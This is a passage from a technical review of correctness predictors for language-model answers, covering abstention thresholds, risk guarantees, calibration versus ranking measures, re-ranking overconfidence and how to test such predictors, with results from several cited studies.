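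Aiming for an average accuracy of 75% would lead to the same mistake. With a threshold of 0.75, 77.5% of the answers shown are right, but only 65% of the 40 answers that score exactly 0.75 are. Showing those 40 loses an average of 0.4 points per answer. The 75% minimum applies to each answer, so even the least reliable answers shown have to meet it.

#### The price of a guarantee

A threshold that works on labelled answers may do worse on new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by calculating an upper bound on the risk. Suppose the system would show *n* of the labelled answers at a given threshold, and *k* of those are wrong. The bound *b* is the risk at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability δ:

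$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If none of the *n* answers is wrong, this reduces to (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = δ. To certify a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, the operator needs 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 accepted answers without an error. One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted answers, and two raise it to 124.

These numbers count only the answers that pass the threshold. If the system answers one question in five, the operator has to label about 295 questions to get 59 accepted answers. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true risk is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting 59 answers in a row right.

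The requirement of 59 applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method instead searches for a threshold, sorting the labelled answers by score and starting in the middle. If the bound is below the target risk, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. A threshold could pass any of these tests by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. With 500 labelled answers there are nine steps, and certifying 5% risk then requires 102 accepted answers without an error.

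With plenty of labels, the guaranteed bound on the error rate is close to the measured rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described in the first section, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images, a target risk of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. At the chosen threshold, the error rate on those images was 0.79% and the bound was 0.99%. With only a few hundred labels, as in Richardson's text-to-SQL experiment, there may be no threshold that passes the test at a strict target.

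The method doesn't need a calibrated score, but the guarantee covers only the average risk on new questions from the same source as the labelled ones. The risk could still exceed the target in some subjects, or when users start asking different questions.

### Uses that depend on the numbers themselves

A tuned threshold suits only one penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 1 point for some users and 9 for others, they need thresholds that correspond to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The operator could tune a threshold for each penalty on the same labelled answers, but a full list of these thresholds is effectively a recalibration map, since it shows which score corresponds to each probability.

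A score that is calibrated on average may still not protect the users with the most to lose, because they may ask harder questions. Suppose half of the answers scored 0.9 go to doctors and half to casual users. If 80% of the doctors' answers and all of the casual users' answers are right, the score is calibrated overall. But a doctor who gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 6 from a wrong one should act only on answers with at least a 0.86 probability of being right. The score of 0.9 is above that threshold, yet acting on these answers loses the doctor an average of 0.4 points each.

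Using one threshold for several subjects can cause errors in both directions. For example, suppose scores are 0.1 too high in law and 0.1 too low in medicine, but calibrated overall because the system gets equally many questions from each subject at every score. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, a threshold of 0.75 lets through legal answers scored 0.8, which are right 70% of the time and lose an average of 0.2 points. It also withholds medical answers scored 0.7, which are right 80% of the time and would have earned an average of 0.2 points. Yan and Guo's Chinese decision model had this kind of hidden error, and the same can happen when one threshold is used for several models.

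The scale also matters for re-ranking when different predictors score the candidates. If one model's answer scores 0.9 and another's scores 0.8, choosing the higher score only makes sense if the two scales are comparable. Recalibrating each predictor separately helps, but the choice only matters when the models disagree, and a predictor calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated on those where they disagree. Suppose two models agree on 90% of the questions where the first model's answer scores 0.9. If that answer is right 96% of the time when they agree and 36% when they disagree, the score is calibrated overall (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.9). When they disagree, the system would still choose the first model's answer over a rival scored 0.6, even if the rival is right half the time.

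Weighted voting also depends on the scale of the scores, and even when they are calibrated, several matching low-scoring answers can outvote a single high-scoring one. Answers scored 0.3 may well be right 30% of the time on average, but matching answers are all right or all wrong together. If they repeat the same misconception, four copies are no more likely to be right than one.

A weighted vote can also turn good probabilities into bad ones. Kim and colleagues added up the scores of matching answers and divided by the total for all answers, so that the results summed to 1. On AIME problems, their probe had a Brier score of 0.086 on its own, but 0.210 after weighted voting with four candidates and 0.122 with 64. One likely reason is that scores that sum to 1 imply that one of the candidates is right, whereas on hard problems they are often all wrong. Dividing by the total also gives the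 first available answer a probability of 1, because it is the only one, so when answers arrived one after another, Kim and colleagues waited until they had more than 16 before applying weighted voting.

Finally, people who see a probability usually have no labelled data to correct it with. A patient who reads that a diagnosis is 90% likely to be right will probably assume the number applies to their own case. If such diagnoses are right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for people with unusual symptoms, some patients will refuse a second opinion they need. Checking calibration within groups can reveal this problem, but only for groups that the evaluator thinks to test and has enough labelled cases for.

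### Why the best of N can be overconfident

A score can be calibrated over all candidates and still be overconfident for the ones that re-ranking selects. Suppose a model always gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and half of its questions are easy. The predictor gives a high score to every answer to an easy question and to 10% of the answers to hard ones.

If each of 100 questions gets one answer, 50 right answers and an average of 5 wrong ones get the high score. A calibrated predictor would set that score to 50/55, or about 0.91, and give the remaining answers 0.

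If the system now generates ten candidates per question and returns the one with the highest score, a hard question has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of producing at least one high-scoring wrong answer. Of the returned answers with a score of 0.91, 50 are right and an average of 32.6 are wrong, so 61% are right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a score of 0.91 implies an average gain of 0.64 points per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.58.

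Re-ranking gives each hard question ten chances to produce a high-scoring wrong answer, so hard questions make up a larger share of the high scores than they did when the predictor was calibrated. This wouldn't happen if the score were calibrated separately for each question and the candidates were independent. In this example, calibrating for each question would mean giving every answer to an easy question a score of 1 and every answer to a hard one a score of 0.

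An evaluator therefore has to measure calibration on the chosen answers alone, using the same number of candidates as the final system. Kim and colleagues did this for their multi-sequence verifier with ECE, the Brier score and reliability diagrams, which plot the share of right answers against the verifier's score. At every number of candidates tested, the verifier's scores for its chosen answers were better calibrated than those of verifiers that judge each candidate separately. However, each verifier was evaluated on the answers it chose itself, so the multi-sequence verifier's lower Brier scores may partly reflect better choices.

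Stopping early involves a similar selection. Kim and colleagues also had the model produce a provisional answer each time it wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The system stopped all 64 parallel attempts as soon as one provisional answer passed a threshold. On MATH, a version of the multi-sequence verifier matched the best accuracy of the other verifiers with less than half as many tokens. But each provisional answer is another chance for a wrong one to pass, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't ensure that 90% of the final answers are right. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing on held-out data.

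### Measuring the points a score would earn

AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, while ECE ignores how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues instead measure the benefit of acting on a score at the threshold τ that the costs imply. Their metric, expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), is

$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\times\text{right answers shown} + \tau\times\text{wrong answers withheld}}{(1-\tau)\times\text{all right answers} + \tau\times\text{all wrong answers}}$$

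A system that shows every right answer and withholds every wrong one gets 1. AUC-EURO averages this over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model is right on half of its questions. A constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and an AUC-EURO of 0.75. A score of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one has a worse ECE, 0.25, but a better AUC-EURO, 0.94. It loses points only at thresholds below 0.25, where the system shows every answer, and from 0.75 upwards, where it shows none. An AUC-EURO of 0.75 isn't necessarily a good result, since a useless constant score can reach it.

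To get better scores, Subramani and colleagues developed the ACUTE protocol. It averages a model's hidden states over the tokens of its answer, then uses a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict from that average whether the answer is right. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, requests to software tools and short summaries of scientific papers, using six models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the last two tasks. The table shows the results for this larger model. Calibration error in the table is a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

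| Score | Tool requests: calibration error | AUC-EURO | Summaries: calibration error | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.261 | 0.510 | 0.146 | 0.701 |
| Same, after Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.788 | 0.082 | 0.781 |
| Same, after isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.795 | 0.082 | 0.778 |
| ACUTE, late layers | 0.063 | 0.872 | 0.087 | 0.784 |

Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers, so the increase from 0.510 to 0.788 on tool requests comes only from the change in scale. ACUTE adds another 0.084 even though it has a higher calibration error than the recalibrated probabilities, presumably because the hidden states contain information that the sequence probability lacks. The late-layer result is for the best of several layers, which may overstate performance, but a version that combined all the layers reached 0.868.

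On summaries, hidden states added almost nothing to recalibration. At the strictest third of thresholds, every method, including the raw probability, had an AUC-EURO of 0.94. Most summaries probably counted as wrong, so withholding nearly everything was already close to ideal.

EURO assumes that the operator derives the threshold from the costs and applies it directly to the score. An operator who tunes thresholds on labelled answers would recover most of the gain from Platt scaling, so 0.510 understates how useful the raw probability is to them.

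#### The same ranking with different results

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) also shows how much the scale of a score matters. The study compared ways of deciding which answers the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B should show. At a required confidence τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ and abstaining earned 0, which is the cost rule in different units. The study averaged the points over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, so even a system that answered every question correctly would average only 0.25 points per question.

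The researchers compared three ways to score the same answers. The simplest was the model's own P(True), and the second was P(True) recalibrated on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. The third was a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters that predicts whether an answer is right. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and recalibrated it on the same 500 questions used for P(True). They tested all three methods on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without recalibrating for NQ-Open.

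| Score | TriviaQA: AUROC | Coverage | Risk | Points | NQ-Open: AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 0.648 | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 0.648 | −0.031 |
| Selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 0.787 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, recalibrating P(True) turned a loss into a gain without changing its AUROC. But the recalibrated score almost never exceeded 0.85, because a well-calibrated score can be high only if the predictor can identify very reliable answers. With a threshold of 0.85, the system showed only 2 of the 2,000 answers using recalibrated P(True). The selector showed 20.9%, and 89% of those were right.

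On NQ-Open, the selector had a slightly higher AUROC than P(True) had on TriviaQA, yet it lost points. At the 0.85 threshold, only 66% of the answers it accepted were correct. The correctness estimates learned on TriviaQA no longer matched the accuracy on the new questions, so abstaining on every question would have scored better.

Some of this loss comes from grading that required answers to match a reference exactly. When a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 that had been marked wrong were right. With these corrections, the selector's result on NQ-Open was −0.004, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.006. Most responses were not reviewed, so it's unclear whether the selector would do better than always abstaining.

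### Stating the penalty in the question

An operator can tell the model the penalty for a mistake instead of applying a threshold from outside. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed doing this in standard tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess is always at least as good as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature.

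Under their proposal, each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and that a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the cost rule solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best for everyone unless the penalty for wrong answers is stated, because higher penalties call for more caution. If the penalty is stated, one model could adapt to it. Ideally, the model would answer when its chance of being right is above the target set by the penalty and abstain otherwise, which they call behavioral calibration. It doesn't have to report a probability, and evaluators can check its behavior by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. Behavioral calibration requires more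 than good ranking, because a model that overestimates all its chances by the same amount could rank its answers well and still answer too often at every target.

#### Can one model follow many targets?

Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. The threshold hardly affected the model's behavior. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control version whose rewards ignored the stated threshold. The best training variant averaged 0.009 points per question, which was less than recalibrated P(True) scored, and differences between the variants were inconsistent across three training runs.

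*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) offers an explanation for an earlier failure of this kind. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. If the penalty for an error is 1 point, the rewards are 1 and −1. If it is 9, they are 1 and −9. After both steps, the rewards become 1 and −1 in either case, so the model gets the same training signal whatever the penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the penalty, and these were rare.

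He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, multiplying them by (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*</sup>, where *p* is the target and *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training. For a given target, this scales all the rewards equally, so it doesn't affect when answering is worthwhile. When they kept *b* at 1 throughout, the model's behavior again stopped depending on the target. Terven and colleagues also used *b* = 1 without dividing by the standard deviation, which may help explain why their model's behavior hardly changed with the target.

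A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using the new method was tested on eight sets of mathematics, science and factual questions. When the target was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 0.9 target.

He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state a calibrated confidence. For RLCR, they showed an answer only when the stated confidence reached the target. With a 30-billion-parameter model, their method earned more points on average across the eight datasets (0.188 against 0.146), even though RLCR's average risk-coverage curve was slightly better. RLCR therefore lost points because the cutoffs based on its stated confidences were in the wrong places. But with the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR earned more (0.173 against 0.153).

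The larger model's results also show how an average can hide large errors. He et al. measured how far accuracy fell below its target, on average, across ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall was 0.1 percentage points when all the questions were pooled, but 36.8 points on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions of which the model answered only 8% correctly.

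## Which correctness predictor should one choose, and how should it be tested?

Predictors that give every answer to a question the same score can't be used for re-ranking, however well they work for abstention. The table compares the main families of predictors. "Labels" here are answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

| Predictor | What it needs | Extra cost | Can it rank answers to the same question? |
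|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities | Almost none | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | A few tokens | Yes, but ties are common |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | A short second pass | Yes |
| Sample agreement | A way to match answers | Several full answers | Yes, if the final answers differ |
| Semantic entropy | A way to group answers by meaning | Several full answers | No |
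| Probe on the question | Hidden states, labels | Almost none | No |
| Probe on the answer | Hidden states, labels | Almost none | Yes |
| Fine-tuned correctness model | Labels, a training run | One pass of a second model | Yes, if it reads the answer |

A high AUROC doesn't show which side of this divide a predictor is on. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) developed a probe for models that answer questions about pictures. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Training also uses the hidden state produced when a black image replaces the picture, and the probe learns to score the real picture higher on questions the model got right. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 0.786 and its ECE was 0.071, both better than those of the seven methods they compared it with. But the hidden state is computed before the model starts its answer,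 so every sampled answer to a question would get the same score.

Combining predictors doesn't necessarily help re-rank answers to the same question. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined a probe on the question with several other scores. The probe and semantic entropy each give one number per question, so their combination gives every answer the same score. Combining the probe with the average token probability can give answers different scores, but the probe adds the same amount to each, so the ranking is the same as with token probability alone.

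For abstention, the same combinations were often worthwhile, because the better single score varied from model to model. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe on the question | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 |

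Qwen3 often gave the same answer each time it was asked a question, even when it was wrong, so many of its errors had a semantic entropy of 0. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores. Across three sets of questions, adding the probe usually improved both AUROC and the risk-coverage curve. The main exception was adding it to semantic entropy on the hardest set, where the probe was less reliable.

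### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

Operators who use P(True) or stated confidence usually ask the model that wrote the answer. This makes sense if the model knows something about its own reliability that other models don't. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2026) tested whether it does by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer.

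| Predictor | Whose answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Qwen is also the stronger model, with 83.5% accuracy on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%, so it is more likely to answer correctly itself.

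Averaging over both predictors cancels out the difference in strength. With only the question, the average AUROC was 0.755 when models judged themselves and 0.743 when they judged each other. With the answer included, it was 0.813 when they judged themselves and 0.830 when they judged each other. Self-knowledge therefore gave a tiny advantage with only the question and a tiny disadvantage with the answer included.

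Fine-tuning might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and each other's answers without any training. Averaging their results gives an AUROC of 0.685 when models judged their own answers and 0.694 when they judged others' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers.

An operator who can afford a stronger model should therefore consider using it as the judge. But these tests only cover asking a model for a verdict, not token probabilities or sample agreement, which come directly from the answering model's behavior.

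### Training one predictor on the records of eight models

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues built one by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on records from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each record contained a question, the model's name, its full response and whether that response was correct. They trained the predictor to judge whether a response was correct by answering "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as its score.

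For comparison, they also trained a separate predictor for each model, using only that model's record of about 10,000 examples. The table compares predictors of whether Gemma3-27B answered correctly on about 3,500 other MMLU questions. Accuracy is how often the predictor's yes-or-no prediction was right.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.789 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
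| Stated confidence, Qwen3-32B | 0.807 | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| Same, with retrieved examples | 0.833 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Trained on Gemma3-27B alone | 0.796 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Trained on eight models | 0.836 | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.836 | 0.016 | 0.865 |

The method in the third row needs no training. For each answer, the system retrieved the five most similar examples from Gemma's record and put them in the prompt. Qwen3-32B then reasoned about the new answer and output a confidence. Its correctness predictions were nearly as accurate as those of the predictor trained on eight models, but its AUROC was 0.069 lower and its ECE was four times as high.

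Accuracy hides this difference because Gemma answers 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always judged its answers correct would be right about 79% of the time. By the AUGRC formula from the third section, the gap in AUROC means about 1.2 more wrong answers per 100 questions asked, averaged over all coverages. A strictly increasing recalibration map could reduce the ECE but could not reduce this gap.

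A predictor trained on eight models' answers had a higher AUROC than predictors trained on a single model's answers, for all eight models on both MMLU and TriviaQA. Average AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.866 on MMLU and from 0.869 to 0.901 on TriviaQA, while ECE hardly changed. The shared predictor saw eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. Longer training alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the shared predictor still had the higher AUROC on Llama3.1-8B's answers (0.912 against 0.894) when both kinds of predictor were trained for as long as it helped.

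#### How much of the AUROC is useful for re-ranking?

Xiao and colleagues say that AUROC is important for re-ranking and selective prediction, but they only test selective prediction. On Llama3-70B's answers, with selective risk capped at 5%, the shared predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than the model's own P(True) and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on that model alone. (These are presumably percentage points.)

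Another of their experiments suggests caution about re-ranking. They trained versions of the predictor that saw less of each answer, and tested them on Llama3.1-8B:

| What the predictor saw | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.390 above chance with the full response and 0.281 above chance with the question alone. About 72% of its advantage over chance was therefore available without the answer, and that part can't help choose between answers to the same question.

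The predictor was trained on eight models' answers to the same questions, so its training data included both right and wrong answers to a given question, which data with one answer per question can't provide. This may well help with re-ranking, but it is untested.

#### New models, new questions

Xiao and colleagues tested the shared predictor on two models that weren't among the eight:

| Whose answers | P(True) | Trained on this model | Trained on eight others |
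|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

An operator could therefore adopt a new answering model without first labelling thousands of its answers. The shared predictor seems to depend little on information about which model gave the answer. When its input was only the question, the chosen option and the answering model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

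Calibration transferred less well to a new dataset than ranking did. A shared predictor trained only on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, about the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 labelled answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

Other predictors have also lost ranking ability on new questions, as Terven and colleagues' selector did on NQ-Open and Richardson's text-to-SQL classifier did on new databases. An operator moving to a new subject therefore needs enough labels to both recalibrate the predictor and measure its AUROC again. Training on more than one kind of question may help. When Xiao and colleagues trained a shared predictor on both MMLU and TriviaQA, AUROC rose by about 0.01 on each, although ECE on TriviaQA got slightly worse.

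The shared predictor took about 0.125 seconds per answer, or 7.3 minutes for the whole MMLU test. The 32-billion-parameter model with retrieved examples took about 2.6 seconds per answer, or two and a half hours for the same test. Running that model once on the test used more computation than training a single-model predictor.

### Another sample, or another kind of score?

Operators of commercial models often can't see hidden states or probabilities, so they are left with stated confidence and sample agreement. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured both on 17 sets of questions, using three open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For each question, the system took the most frequent answer among its samples and averaged the stated confidence of the responses that gave it. A combined score was the plain average of this confidence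 and agreement.

| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples gave a higher AUROC than using either score alone with eight. With only two samples, agreement is very coarse because the answers either match or don't, and its AUROC was just 0.63 to 0.71. But it adds information that stated confidence lacks. The rank correlation between the two scores was lowest with few samples, when combining them helped most, and rose with the number of samples. The exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both scores had some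 weight.

Mathematics gained about twice as much as the other areas, but much of that gain comes from AIME, which contributes only 60 problems. AUROC on AIME rose from 0.664 with one stated confidence to 0.895 with both scores and two samples. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics falls from 12.9 points to 7.9, compared with 6.4 in the other two areas. On the two remaining mathematics sets, combining the scores from two samples was barely better than stated confidence from eight. Going from two samples to eight still helped more in mathematics than elsewhere, adding about 4 points compared with about 2.

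Combining scores helps less when one of them is poor. On law questions with eight samples, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.594, agreement had 0.668 and the combination had 0.681. Asking the model to review its whole reasoning in a second pass didn't help much either. In mathematics, the best version of this had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 for simply asking the model to give its confidence along with its answer.

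A second sample roughly doubles the cost of answering, which is significant for models that can write tens of thousands of tokens per response, but it's worth the money for abstention. These figures are weak evidence about re-ranking, because each AUROC compares the most frequent answers to different questions rather than different answers to the same question. The most frequent answers also change with the number of samples, so part of the trend could come from changes in which answers are correct rather than from better scores.

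### Choosing for a particular system

When there are no labels and only the model's text is available, averaging stated confidence and agreement over two samples is a sensible starting point. If the model's probabilities are also available, token probability and P(True) take little enough compute to be worth trying. P(True) from a stronger model may predict correctness better than P(True) from the answering model.

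Training a predictor is worthwhile with a few thousand labelled answers. A probe on the answer's hidden states adds almost no computation, but most commercial systems don't expose those states. It also has to be retrained when the answering model changes. A fine-tuned correctness model that reads the text works with any answering model and can carry over to a new one, but it requires running a second model.

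Speed and cost can determine which predictor to choose when there are many questions. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write no text and only return a probability for each option. The four models accessed over the internet typically took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.4 to 6.5 seconds for GPT-6 Sol, a leading general model from OpenAI. They cost $0.01 to $0.14 per thousand questions, compared with $0.96 to $5.54 for GPT-6 Sol. But all four chose the right option less often than GPT-6 Sol on difficult diagnoses.

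#### Ranking or calibration when picking a version

Training produces many versions of a predictor, and the developer has to pick one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran 50 trials with different settings for each of five random seeds and chose among them using a composite score for AUROC and calibration.

Choosing a correctness predictor by a composite of AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) can favor the one that ranks answers less well, because of a calibration error that recalibration would fix. For example, if the composite is the average of AUROC and 1 − ECE, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.12 scores 0.865, while one with an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.03 scores 0.885. If recalibration lowers the first predictor's ECE to 0.03 and leaves its AUROC unchanged, its score rises to 0.91.

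Xiao and colleagues' own settings show how this can happen. They trained on 16 examples at a time because this gave the lowest calibration error for a predictor of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Smaller batches gave more accurate verdicts but worse calibration:

| Examples per batch | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.792 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.146 | 0.052 |

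After recalibration, which here means fitting a smooth curve, the predictor trained on four examples at a time had the lowest ECE of the three. It had also been slightly more accurate than the chosen predictor. The differences are small and the comparison doesn't include AUROC, so it doesn't show which predictor ranks best.

If labels will be available for recalibration, it's better to recalibrate every version first and then compare AUROC or, preferably, the error rate at the intended coverage. A composite makes more sense when the predictor will be used on new subjects without labels to correct it, as in the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who trained on one set of questions and also tested on six others.

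Recalibrating a predictor that is already well calibrated can make it worse. On TriviaQA, Xiao and colleagues found that Platt scaling raised the shared predictor's ECE by an average of 0.013 and isotonic regression raised it by 0.005.

### Testing the predictor

#### Match the measure to the use

For abstention, an evaluator needs one graded answer per question and the risk-coverage curve, plus a calibration measure if anyone will act on the estimated probabilities themselves. For re-ranking, the evaluator needs several graded answers per question to calculate within-question AUROC, and should also run the selection with the intended number of candidates.

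The rheumatology study shows what can go wrong when a single AUROC is used for both. It used 70 patient descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses proposed by other AI systems, so choosing among them is a form of re-ranking. The right diagnosis was on the list in 52 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one of the models that return only probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.876 and chose the right diagnosis in 33 cases, while GPT-6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.872 and chose it in 40. These AUROCs compare the confidence of chosen diagnoses across different patients, so they don't measure how well either model chooses among the candidates for one patient.

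In the other 18 cases, every candidate was wrong, but six of the nine model setups still gave at least one of these forced choices a probability of 0.90 or more. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases. Tests of a system that re-ranks and then abstains should therefore include questions whose candidates are all wrong.

The same study shows why one should report both AUROC and calibration. The model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 on the 52 cases but an ECE of 0.331. Its average probability was 0.73, but only 40% of its choices were right. Of the 15 choices with a probability of 0.90 or more, 11 were right, whereas the probabilities implied at least 13 or 14.

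Recalibration could correct the estimates, but accuracy would still be low. To keep selective risk within 5% at 40% accuracy, a threshold would have to accept right answers at about 28 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

#### Include a simple baseline

A trained predictor can score well by relying on length or formatting. Kirin's selector based on surface features did as well as a probe until the test excluded unreadable answers. An evaluator can check for this by training a small classifier on features such as the answer's length and format, whether it was cut off, and the subject of the question. Comparing the two AUROCs shows how much the full predictor adds beyond these features.

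A predictor that sees only the question is another useful baseline, and Xiao and colleagues tested one. They also found that showing the predictor the full response instead of just the chosen option raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.890, which they attribute to how models phrase their answers. The improvement could reflect meaningful signs of doubt, or it could partly reflect response length. A surface-feature baseline would have helped to show whether length contributed.

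#### Check the labels

Grading errors affect every measure and are most harmful when wrong answers are rare. If 2% of the answers a system gives are wrong and the grader also marks 2% of the right ones as wrong, the measured risk is about 4%. An operator with a 3% risk limit would then reject a system that meets it.

Strict matching is a common reason that right answers get marked wrong. In their text-to-SQL test, Xiao and colleagues counted a query as right only if it matched the reference query, although differently written queries can return the same result. Exact matching also marked many right answers wrong in the study by Terven and colleagues. Language models are often better graders. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used one to grade all their answers, and people agreed with it on 98.3% of 350 sampled items.

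A grader with high average agreement can still be biased toward long answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and 60% of each are right. The grader makes no mistakes on short answers but accepts half of the wrong long ones, perhaps because they sound thorough. It then marks 80% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones as right. Scoring long answers above short ones would give a measured AUROC of 0.62, although length is unrelated to correctness here. A predictor trained on these labels would learn to score long answers higher, and re-ranking would then select them.

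To detect this, the evaluator should have people grade a sample that includes long and short answers with both high and low scores, then compare the automatic grader's mistakes across these groups. High-scoring answers that the automatic grader marked wrong should be checked especially carefully, because a few of them can determine whether a strict risk target looks achievable.

#### Count the errors and report intervals

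The precision of AUROC depends on whichever group is smaller, the right answers or the wrong ones. On 172 rheumatology exam questions, GPT-6 Luna made 4 errors and GPT-6 Sol made 1. Madrid-García and colleagues reported no AUROC for either model because they required at least five right and five wrong answers. With four errors, each error is in a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.25.

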